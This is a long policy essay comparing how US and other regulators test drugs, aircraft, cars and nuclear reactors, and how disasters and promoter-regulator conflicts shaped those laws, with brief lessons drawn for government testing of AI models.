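# Government safety testing in aviation, drugs, vehicles and nuclear power, and its lessons for AI model testing

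## How governments check dangerous products before and after sale

Governments regulate dangerous products by setting standards, requiring evidence that products meet them, and giving an agency the power to keep a product off the market or act against it after it goes on sale. The United States and most other industrial countries regulate medicines, aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors this way. The rules differ considerably in who produces the evidence and who makes the final decision.

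Regulators face much the same difficulty in each industry. A company knows its own product best, holds most of the data on it, and gains from a favourable result, while the regulator must decide knowing less. To redo all of the company's work, a regulator would need laboratories, test pilots and clinics on the scale of the industry's own. American regulators do not have these, so they accept part of the company's work as given and choose where to check.

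Governments now face the same choice over advanced AI models, so writers on AI policy often cite aircraft and drugs. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, to ask whether states should test AI models themselves, support private auditors or do both. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, as they do in aviation and nuclear power, because the possible harm is severe and uncertain, developers' claims are costly to verify and the test information is sensitive.

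In the United States, five agencies regulate drugs, aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale, and its largest centre handles both prescription and over-the-counter drugs (FDA, *How Drugs are Developed and Approved*). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees the design and production of civil aircraft. In July 2025 the FAA counted more than 1,300 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other professionals in its certification service. For cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces the federal safety standards, the first of which date from 1967, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates exhaust emissions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the civilian use of radioactive materials (Coyne, 2024), including in power reactors.

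### The four tasks

Every testing regime has to assign four tasks: choosing the test, running it, judging the result, and deciding whether the product may go on sale. Stein and colleagues cover the first three, which they call developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it, but leave enforcement aside. The decision on sale should be treated as a separate task because an agency may judge a product expertly and still lack the power to stop its sale.

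| Product and regulator | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Who judges the result | Who decides on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug (FDA) | The company proposes trials; the FDA reviews the plan before human trials start | The company | FDA staff, from the company's data | The FDA |
| Airliner design (FAA) | The FAA sets the standards and the flight tests it finds necessary; the company proposes methods | The company; the FAA may add tests of its own | The FAA, partly through company employees it has authorised | The FAA |
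| Car, crash safety (NHTSA) | The maker, for its own certificate; NHTSA, for later checks | The maker before sale; laboratories under contract to NHTSA afterwards | The maker before sale; NHTSA afterwards | The maker; NHTSA can later press for a recall |
| Car, emissions (EPA) | The EPA | The maker; the EPA repeats some tests | The EPA | The EPA |
| Power reactor (NRC) | The applicant, within NRC rules and guidance | The applicant; the NRC recalculates a sample | NRC staff | The NRC, by approving designs and licensing plants |

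The company does most of the testing in every row of the table, and for drugs it does nearly all of it. A company must test its drug first and send the evidence to a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists at the FDA. The FDA's *Development & Approval Process* says the reviewing centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from limited research on standards. The FDA generally expects two well-designed clinical trials, to guard against chance or bias in the first, but it may accept one if the disease is rare.

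The FDA does not run drug trials itself, but it keeps some control by having a say in their design. The company that runs a drug's trials and applies for its approval, known as the sponsor, must first submit its plan for human testing, which the FDA reviews to make sure that the trials do not expose people to unreasonable risk. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, a sponsor may also ask to meet the agency and agree on the design and size of the main trials. They put any agreement in writing, and after testing begins it can change only with the sponsor's written consent or if the director of the reviewing division finds that a substantial scientific issue has emerged. Fixing the design in advance matters because a company free to pick its measure of success after seeing the results could nearly always find one that looked good.

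Stein and colleagues place aviation among the regimes where public bodies are heavily involved in all three of the steps they describe, including collecting evidence. But the FAA's regulations leave more of the evidence collection to the company than this classification suggests. Under the aircraft rules in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, the company applying for certification carries out all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance. It completes the necessary ground tests and sends the FAA a flight test report, which the company's own test pilot must sign if the aircraft is an airliner. It then carries out the further flight tests the FAA finds necessary, including at least 300 hours of operation if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours if it does not.

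The FAA has the right to test an aircraft itself, a right the FDA seldom exercises with the products it regulates. Under the eCFR's *Inspection and tests* rule, an applicant must allow the agency to make any flight or ground test it needs. Unless the agency agrees, the applicant may not alter the aircraft between showing that it conforms to the design and presenting it for the FAA's test. This keeps the company from presenting an aircraft that differs from the one it showed to conform.

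A reactor is harder to test because nobody can cause a meltdown in a full-size plant, so much of the evidence comes from calculation. Under the eCFR, reactor design applicants must supply a safety analysis of the facility and its structures, systems and components. In a newer set of reactor rules, the eCFR's *Design requirements* section accepts analysis, test programmes, prototype testing, operating experience, or a combination of these as proof for each design feature.

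NRC staff can then run a confirmatory test, which is a test or calculation the regulator runs or commissions to check a result the company has submitted. The agency has its own computer codes for fuel behaviour, coolant flow, neutron behaviour and severe accidents, according to the NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* page. But the NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), a guide for reviewers of new reactors, tells staff to recalculate only a sample of the company's cases and to have a manager approve the need. It also warns them against basing a finding on their own calculation alone. If the two results differ significantly, staff must ask the company to explain and must base their conclusion on what the company then places on the official record, so the burden of proof stays with the company even when the government has run its own calculation.

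### Premarket approval and self-certification

Under premarket approval, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence and given permission. With self-certification, the maker declares its product compliant and sells it, and the regulator checks afterwards. New drugs and airliner designs need premarket approval. The FAA approves an airliner design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to operate. Under the definitions in the eCFR, the NRC can also approve a standard reactor design once for use at many sites, without repeating the review.

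Car manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale or certify that they meet its standards, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Under the U.S. Code, a vehicle cannot be sold unless it meets the standards and carries a certification, which the manufacturer gives to the dealer at delivery. The Code's section on certification bars a manufacturer from issuing a certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. Violations of the vehicle safety law can cost up to $27,168 each.

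Companies run tests and sign declarations under both rules. Even an applicant for a type certificate must certify to the FAA that it has complied with the requirements. The rules differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. If the FDA never finishes a review, the drug stays off the market, so the company bears the delay. People can buy and drive a new car that NHTSA has never examined, so the public bears the harm from any undetected fault.

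By this test, the FAA is formally right when it says it has never let companies self-certify their aircraft, because the agency itself grants the permission. But it authorises company employees to make some findings on its behalf, a practice that drew criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Manufacturers can certify their products without a crash test. SEMA, a trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts, advises companies that they need a reasonable basis for certification, which may be engineering analysis, physical testing or computer simulation. NHTSA then checks a selection of products on the market. Its compliance office buys cars from ordinary dealers and has contract laboratories test them, a programme that has run since 1968, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*. If a car appears to fail, the agency investigates, and the manufacturer may examine the car and question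 the laboratory staff. If the evidence still shows a failure and no recall follows, the agency can hold a public hearing and formally decide that the car does not comply.

An advantage of testing cars after they go on sale, over premarket review, is that the agency tests the car a customer would get. A prototype submitted for approval may have been built more carefully than later production cars. The disadvantage is that the cars are already on the road by the time a test reveals a fault.

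Cars may get the looser rule partly because of how their standards are written. Congress requires each vehicle safety standard to be practicable, to meet a safety need and to be stated in objective terms, so a manufacturer can find out for itself, before sale, whether it complies. Drug approval has no equally definite test, so a company could hardly certify its own drug. The FDA weighs benefit against risk, and for a life-threatening disease with no other treatment it may accept dangers that it would refuse in a drug for a milder condition. The FDA acknowledges that it and the drug maker may reach different conclusions from the same data, and that its own reviewers may disagree with one another.

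The explanation is incomplete, though, because the opposite rule applies to the same car's emissions. Emission limits are objective too, yet the U.S. Code requires the EPA to test a new vehicle or have its maker do so, and to issue a certificate of conformity, valid for at most a year, only if the vehicle passes. According to TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, the maker supplies the test car and must choose the configuration in each group that it expects to pollute most. The EPA then runs confirmatory tests on some vehicles, selecting a few itself and others at random. It issued more than 3,600 certificates a year in 2007 and 2008. Premarket approval is therefore workable for cars, and the choice between the two rules partly reflects the events that led Congress to pass each law.

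In aviation and nuclear power, a novel design brings more scrutiny before the product enters use, while in vehicle safety it can bring less. If an aircraft has an unusual feature that existing standards do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions that the applicant must meet before approval. The NRC may perform a confirmatory calculation when a novel feature has too little regulatory history. In 2016, NHTSA told Google that a manufacturer could not validly certify a vehicle unless the agency could verify compliance using its own test procedures. It later withdrew that position. A manufacturer may now certify a design that the government's published tests cannot accommodate, though the vehicle must still meet the standards.

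The FDA can approve some drugs before the evidence is complete. Under accelerated approval, available since 1992, it can allow the sale of a drug for a serious condition because the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measure reasonably likely to predict benefit to patients. The company must then run further trials, and the FDA may withdraw approval if they fail to confirm the benefit. Some testing happens after the drug goes on sale, as with cars, but the FDA must still approve the drug first.

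### Three kinds of independence

People who call for independent testing can mean at least three things by it, and a regulator may have one without the others.

A tester's independence from the company tested depends on who picks the tester and who pays. Stein and colleagues consider auditors prone to leniency when the company they audit selects them, because they hope to be selected again. A laboratory that crash-tests a car under contract to NHTSA has no such reason to please the carmaker. The same laboratory would be less independent if the carmaker had hired it.

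Testers may also be only partly independent of a company, because they may still rely on its information. NRC reviewers sometimes take design parameters from the application, run them through their own code and compare the results with the applicant's. This should reveal mistakes in the applicant's method but could miss mistakes in the parameters, which is presumably why the NRC tells staff to understand the basis of those figures before they begin.

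A safety agency can also be independent of the ministry that promotes its industry. An engineer with no tie to any manufacturer may still report to a minister who wants more exports, cheaper power or a national champion. The engineer may then soften a finding without pressure from any company. This kind of independence depends on the agency's legal duties and its place in government, so conflict-of-interest rules for individual staff do little to secure it.

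The last is independence from the source of funds. FDA reviewers do not work for drug companies, but a large share of the money for their reviews comes from user fees, which regulated companies pay to fund the regulator's work. These fees differ from those paid to a hired auditor because the company cannot choose another agency to review its application. They can still give the agency a reason to care about the industry's goodwill, especially when the fees are renegotiated. Tax funding removes that tie but leaves the agency dependent on the legislators who set its budget, who may have an aircraft factory or a reactor in their districts.

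## Disasters and the laws that required testing

Many scholars hold that governments regulate a dangerous product only after it has killed people. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls this view commonplace and summarizes it: a dramatic event shows the harm an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with new rules. The main rival account, capture theory, holds that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. American drug law fits the disaster account best, although disasters explain less of its history than they seem to.

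### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In 1937 no American law required a company to test a drug before selling it. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated and misbranded drugs, but a company could legally sell a poisonous drug if the drug met its own stated standard and had an honest label.

In the summer of 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a new treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) says that a few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would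 have revealed the danger.

The FDA could seize the product only because an elixir contains alcohol and this one did not, which let the agency charge misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it. Almost all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search, which recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* records that the owner pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $16,800.

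A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress since June 1933, but it would not have required anyone to test a drug. It would have let the FDA act against a drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed, but only after the drug went on sale. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers, a law professor who helped to draft the original bill, wrote that he thought Congress would have rejected a general licensing system, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve its scientific and administrative problems. He added that the deaths could quite possibly have happened even if one of the pending bills had already become law.

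After the deaths, members of both houses introduced bills on new drugs, and Congress added the House version to the larger bill. Under the resulting Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to apply to the government before selling a new drug. The application had to include the company's safety studies, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods, samples and the proposed label. The government could refuse if the tests were inadequate or did not show the drug to be safe. But if it did nothing for 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling. The Senate version would have required an official finding in the drug's favour, which is closer to how premarket approval works today.

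The elixir therefore changed what the bill required, but it is less clear whether the bill would have failed without it. Ballentine writes that the deaths hastened enactment, while Cavers recalled that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Opposition also continued after the deaths. Apple growers, who used sprays containing lead and arsenic, wanted the courts to have more power over the government's limits on residues. On 1 June 1938 the House passed the bill with a court-review clause so broad that the Secretary of Agriculture had said he would rather keep the old law. Negotiators from the two houses then softened the clause.

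Earlier poisonings had not led Congress to require tests. The head of the FDA pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had already killed and blinded people, and that cinchophen, often recommended for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. The elixir deaths may have had more effect because they came within weeks of each other and had one obvious cause.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

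In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill already widely used in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, because her supervisors expected an easy case. Under the 1938 Act, approval was automatic unless she objected within 60 days. In an account published by the FDA, Kelsey explains that a reviewer could prevent this by declaring an application incomplete and listing its faults.

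Kelsey and her two fellow reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found faults in Merrell's application. The company had sent reports from about 30 doctors, but Kelsey judged many to be testimonials rather than scientific studies. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked long use of the drug to peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet. She reasoned that a drug that could damage an adult's nerves in a few months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine. She asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy, but Merrell had only a study of women in late pregnancy. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label, but had still not satisfied the FDA when the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961 over a possible link with birth defects.

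The 1938 Act kept thalidomide off the American market, while thousands of children elsewhere were born with severe deformities. But the Act did little to control trials. Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors and told some that it would soon be on sale and that they didn't need to worry much about records. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about 20,000 patients received the drug, at least 207 of them pregnant. FDA staff traced about 17 affected births in the United States, and Kelsey recalled that in about half of them the mother had obtained the drug overseas.

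As in 1937, a bill was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced it in 1961 after hearings on drug prices, and it proposed requiring proof that drugs worked and limiting drug patents. By mid-1962 the bill was losing momentum, and in July Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive it. The *Washington Post* then published the story of Kelsey's review. Kelsey later said that years of fighting over drug law "suddenly melted away", and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that autumn.

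The FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* explains that the amendments required companies to show substantial evidence that a drug was effective for its intended use, as well as the proof of safety already required. They also replaced automatic approval with a requirement for the FDA's explicit approval. Together with regulations that followed in 1963, they required companies to send the FDA chemical data, animal studies and trial plans before giving a drug to people. A late amendment by Senator Jacob Javits required doctors to get patients' consent before giving them an unapproved drug, with some exceptions.

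The requirement to prove effectiveness came from Kefauver's bill and had little to do with thalidomide, which did help people to sleep. The rules on trials and consent responded directly to what Merrell had done. The 1962 law therefore only partly supports the idea that a disaster helps a bill already drafted to pass, because Congress also added to the bill and dropped Kefauver's patent limits, which the public outcry had not made more acceptable to their opponents.

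### The Cutter polio vaccine

The United States already had a licensing law for vaccines when a vaccine caused an epidemic in 1955. Congress had passed the law in 1902, after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis. Under that law, the Laboratory of Biologics Control, part of the National Institutes of Health, decided whether manufacturers could release their vaccines.

Jonas Salk's polio vaccine contained virus treated with formaldehyde, which was meant to make the virus harmless but still able to produce immunity. The government laboratory learned before the vaccine's large field trial that manufacturers could not always achieve this. In March 1954, two of the first six lots it tested contained live virus, and two more failed the manufacturers' own tests, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955).

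Because of those failures, the committee advising the trial's sponsor, a polio charity, postponed the trial for four weeks. It recommended going ahead after ten new batches and a study of about 7,500 children gave no sign of live virus. Before any vaccine could be used in the trial, samples had to pass tests in the manufacturer's, Salk's and the government's laboratories. The trial used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, and showed that the vaccine worked.

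The government dropped this triple check for vaccine on general sale. On 12 April 1955, the day the trial's results came out, it licensed six manufacturers, including Cutter Laboratories in California. By the next day it had released 13 lots, four of them Cutter's. It cleared most lots by reviewing the manufacturers' written records of production and testing. Before release, government scientists completed tissue-culture tests, which use living cells to detect live virus, on only about half of the lots, and monkey tests on six.

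Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory, may have given a more specific warning. According to Infinite Women's *Bernice Eddy*, a short online biography, she found in 1954 that three of six Cutter samples had paralysed monkeys, and she told her supervisor. The official calendar of events records the failures of March 1954 but has no entry for this.

Officials released the vaccine despite the known failures because they believed that the manufacturing process gave a wide margin of safety. They could not have learned otherwise from the records they read, because manufacturers submitted records only for the lots they wanted to sell, not for those they had thrown away. When investigators saw the full production history that May, they found that live virus had quite often survived past the point at which the process should have destroyed it.

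Testing the finished vaccine could miss small amounts of live virus. The 40 lots released by 27 April averaged about 260 litres each. If a lot that size held one infectious particle per litre, evenly mixed, a half-litre sample would contain none about 61 per cent of the time (e^−0.5), and the lot would pass with about 260 infectious particles in it. A larger sample would catch more bad lots, but only testing the whole lot could rule out live virus.

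Reports of paralysed children reached the government on 25 and 26 April, and Cutter recalled its vaccine the next day. By late May investigators had counted 69 polio cases, 59 of them paralytic, among roughly 409,000 people given Cutter's vaccine. That was 17 cases per 100,000 in a month, compared with fewer than one for the other manufacturers' vaccine. In 43 of the 55 paralytic cases with complete records, the paralysis began in the injected limb. Vaccinated children also appear to have infected their families. DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President About the Polio Vaccine Situation* puts the final toll higher, at an estimated 200,000 people infected, about 164 paralysed and 10 dead.

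On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended halting vaccination, and within three weeks all six manufacturers had accepted stricter requirements. These made sampling more uniform and added tests at two critical points in production, including one on vaccine in its final containers. The Public Health Service also planned to turn the requirements, which until then had only been guides, into binding regulations. It placed scientists in the manufacturers' plants and made the laboratory a separate division with more staff.

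However, it decided to put little effort into repeating the manufacturers' tests, which it said "adds little to the safety factor". It preferred tests during production and research into what each test could detect. The government made all these changes without a new law because the 1902 Act already gave it control over the product.

### The 1966 vehicle safety Act

No single crash led to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Road accidents killed about 47,000 Americans in 1965, mostly one or two at a time, and the annual toll had exceeded 30,000 in most years since the 1930s. The number of deaths alone therefore does not explain why Congress acted in 1966 rather than decades earlier.

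A public campaign had more to do with when Congress passed car safety legislation in 1966. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that carmakers were neglecting known ways to protect the people in their cars. The following March, the president of General Motors apologised before a Senate subcommittee because the company had hired detectives to investigate Nader. Both houses passed safety bills that summer without a dissenting vote. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* lists Nader's work among the events that scholars credit with new regulation, but says only that the work "purportedly" led to the car safety rules.

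The Act's reliance on self-certification fits the problem the campaigners described. Massengill had not investigated the dangers of a product it sold, so Congress required investigation before sale. Carmakers, by contrast, already knew about seat belts and safer steering columns but did not always fit them, so Congress could deal with this by requiring objective minimum standards and penalising companies that fell short.

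The short timetable was also a practical reason not to require government approval of each model. The Act called for the first standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months after the president signed it, and told officials to base them on existing standards. A new agency could hardly have started approving every model on the American market in that time.

### Aircraft and reactors

Federal aircraft certification began largely because the industry wanted it. In the early 1920s anyone in the United States could build an aircraft and sell rides in it, and accidents were common. Industry leaders believed that commercial flying would not grow until the public trusted it, so they asked for federal safety rules. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce air traffic rules.

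The Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in September 1925, killing 14 people. President Coolidge appointed a board on aviation policy within days, and its report helped to bring about the Air Commerce Act of 1926. The disaster probably affected the Act's date more than its substance. Congress had already been considering civil aviation bills for several years, and a rule for commercial aeroplanes was not an obvious response to the loss of a military airship.

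Reactor licensing is a clearer counterexample. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a government licence for any privately owned reactor, three years before the first full-scale American civilian nuclear power plant began to supply electricity. There had been no accident at a civilian power plant, because none existed yet, but the atomic bomb and a 1952 accident that damaged the core of a Canadian government research reactor had already shown the danger.

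The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened federal control of nuclear reactors. A 1946 Act had reserved them to the government, and the new law let companies own them on condition that they were licensed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which issued the licences, was also responsible for promoting the industry.

Both industries needed the government, one for public confidence and the other for legal permission. Drug companies in the 1930s had less to gain. Cavers noted that even the firms most likely to benefit from higher standards feared the burdens of regulation more than they valued the benefits. Industry support can therefore lead to testing laws without a disaster, though it may also give companies more influence over the rules.

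### Timing and content

Governments have sometimes required testing without a disaster. But when an industry can block a law, a disaster or scandal can make it too politically risky for politicians to keep siding with the industry. This best describes 1962, when Kefauver's bill was stalling and then passed within months. In 1938, some kind of law would probably have passed even without a disaster.

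Disasters also affect the content of laws, but mainly on the point that the disaster exposed. The elixir led to a rule on safety tests before sale, and thalidomide led to rules on trials and consent. On other points, legislators tend to use whatever proposals are ready. Proof of effectiveness became law this way after thalidomide, though the disaster had little to do with effectiveness. People who draft proposals before anything goes wrong therefore have a good deal of influence. A law passed after a disaster can also leave a closely related danger uncovered. The 1938 Act controlled the sale of new drugs but hardly touched their distribution for trials, so 22 years later Merrell could give thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors while Kelsey was still asking whether it was safe.

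## Separating the regulator from the promoter of an industry

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear weapons programme and both promoted and licensed civilian reactors. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that these duties were incompatible within one agency. They wrote as historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work, so they had some stake in that conclusion, but they also credit the AEC with careful early safety rules.

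### The AEC's two duties

AEC officials knew that a serious accident could destroy the industry they were trying to create. They also did not want strict rules to deter utilities, which were already reluctant to invest. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.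 The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy only if the committee kept it confidential.

In August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

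Congress responded in 1957 by writing the advisory committee into law and making its reports on licence applications public. The Joint Committee's staff had also considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people.

### Emergency cooling and the hearings of 1972–73

The conflict became more serious as reactors grew. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although nobody had operated one much larger than 200. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a reactor shuts down. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Experts had trusted the containment building around a small reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted, but in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that containment might fail in such an accident. Public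 safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps in water after a leak, and engineers had very little experimental evidence that it would work.

In 1963 the AEC's contractor in Idaho began work on the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor whose cooling pipe engineers would deliberately break. They expected to run the experiment in 1968. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) describes how the project stalled. The AEC's regulators needed the results but had no research budget. The division that developed reactors controlled the project, and its director, Milton Shaw, thought it wasteful to study an accident that he believed good engineering would prevent. Shaw also imposed quality standards from the nuclear navy, which caused long delays, and construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC also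 moved money from LOFT to fast breeder reactors, over the complaints of its regulatory staff and the advisory committee.

The AEC did pay for some other cooling tests. It hired Westinghouse and General Electric to test their own emergency systems, as Leyse (2018) points out in *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*, a guest post for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Between November 1970 and March 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests of emergency cooling on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of the water flowed out through the broken pipe. The researchers had not expected this, and the result cast doubt on the calculations the AEC relied on to approve reactors, although the model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that real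 cooling systems would fail.

The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information about them even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were pressing for faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the fast breeder. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim cooling requirements, which took effect without the usual comment period and would force some plants to run at lower power. News of the tests came out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the requirements vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC then agreed to public hearings.

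The hearings opened in January 1972 and filled 135 days over a year and a half. Much of the argument was about whether computer programs could predict what would happen after a pipe broke. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their superiors in 1971 that the programs were not reliable enough to base licensing on. The hearings put such disagreements among the AEC's experts on the front pages. Relations inside the agency were so bad that in 1972 a group of Idaho scientists met a reporter from *Science* secretly, at night, on a back street.

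The final rule made small but important changes to the interim requirements. The AEC's leaders may well have been right that the cooling systems would work. In December 1978 the NRC finally ran the LOFT experiment, which Time described as a nuclear accident in miniature, and the emergency water cooled the fuel. But they did not have that evidence in 1971, when they hid from Congress a result that showed how uncertain they were.

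### What the 1974 Act divided

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) presented the split as a response to growing criticism that regulating nuclear power conflicted with promoting it. The oil embargo of 1973 was also a factor. Nixon had asked for a separate licensing agency partly because he hoped it would license plants faster. The Act therefore appealed both to people who distrusted nuclear power and to people who wanted more of it.

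The NRC, led by five commissioners, took over licensing and safety regulation. Reactor development, nuclear weapons and the national laboratories went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A budget memo in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) gives figures of about 1,900 employees and $140 million for the NRC, and 7,124 employees and $4.2 billion for the research agency.

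The Act also gave the NRC its own research office and, according to the NRC (2014), a substantial research budget. This addressed the problem that had left the AEC's regulators waiting for LOFT. But the laboratories stayed with the promoter, so the NRC still commissions research from them.

### The argument for separation

Advocates of separation argue that promoting an industry and regulating it can require opposite decisions. Safety is good for the industry over several decades, as Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) officials would have pointed out. But a delay loses the promoter money and prestige this year, and the accident it might prevent would probably never happen even without the delay.

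According to this argument, an agency with both duties will usually put promotion first when the evidence is uncertain. Walker and Wellock explain that AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would answer the safety questions than that someone would build the reactors. The Detroit permit and the money taken from LOFT fit this explanation. However, the AEC's regulators did impose some requirements that the industry opposed.

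A single agency can also settle the conflict between promotion and safety in private, while two agencies with different duties are more likely to put their disagreement on record, where legislators and the public can see it. The reports the AEC withheld in 1956 and 1971 are the best evidence for separation, because in both cases the agency's own experts had raised the problem and its leaders kept it from Congress.

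The argument's last and weakest assumption is that a separate regulator will find the dangers and be free to act on them. In 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on, a failure that separating the regulator had not corrected.

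The argument applies to any testing body inside a department that is meant to help an industry grow, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department and tests AI models.

### Japan and the FAA

Japan kept the two duties together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the electricity supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the regulators and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total power failure. The regulators had not made the owner fix the problem. The commission called the regulators' independence a mockery, but also blamed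 their lack of expertise, which had left them dependent on the companies.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the Environment Ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The Authority required every reactor to meet new standards before restarting. In 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, Tsuruga 2, because the Authority could not rule out an active fault beneath it. Advocates of separation would expect such a decision, but the disaster had also changed the standards and public opinion, so it is hard to say how much the separation contributed.

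The FAA had a milder version of the same conflict, because the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required it both to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing 110 people, and critics accused the FAA of overseeing the airline too leniently. That autumn Congress made safety the agency's highest priority and deleted the word "promoting" from its duties towards civil aeronautics, but kept "encouraging and developing". The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions.

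Congress moved the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators into a new agency with its own budget and leaders, but at the FAA it mainly changed the wording of the law. The FAA's later record, including its approval of the 737 MAX, is therefore weak evidence about the effects of separating regulators from promoters.

### The case against separation

A regulator with no responsibility for an industry's growth has little reason to consider the harm that delay causes. The public will blame it for an accident, but seldom for the pollution from a coal plant that kept running because a reactor opened late.

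Delay was already a complaint under the AEC. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, while its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 per cent. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about one year to more than 18 months. One utility executive said the AEC's reviewers had "no serious economic discipline". A regulator with too few staff can evidently be slow even when its leaders want more reactors.

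In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks with too little regard for the cost. He pointed out that only two of the reactors it has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because for years the NRC had few new proposals to approve. Walker and Wellock record that by 1986 utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978 and were cancelling ones they had planned.

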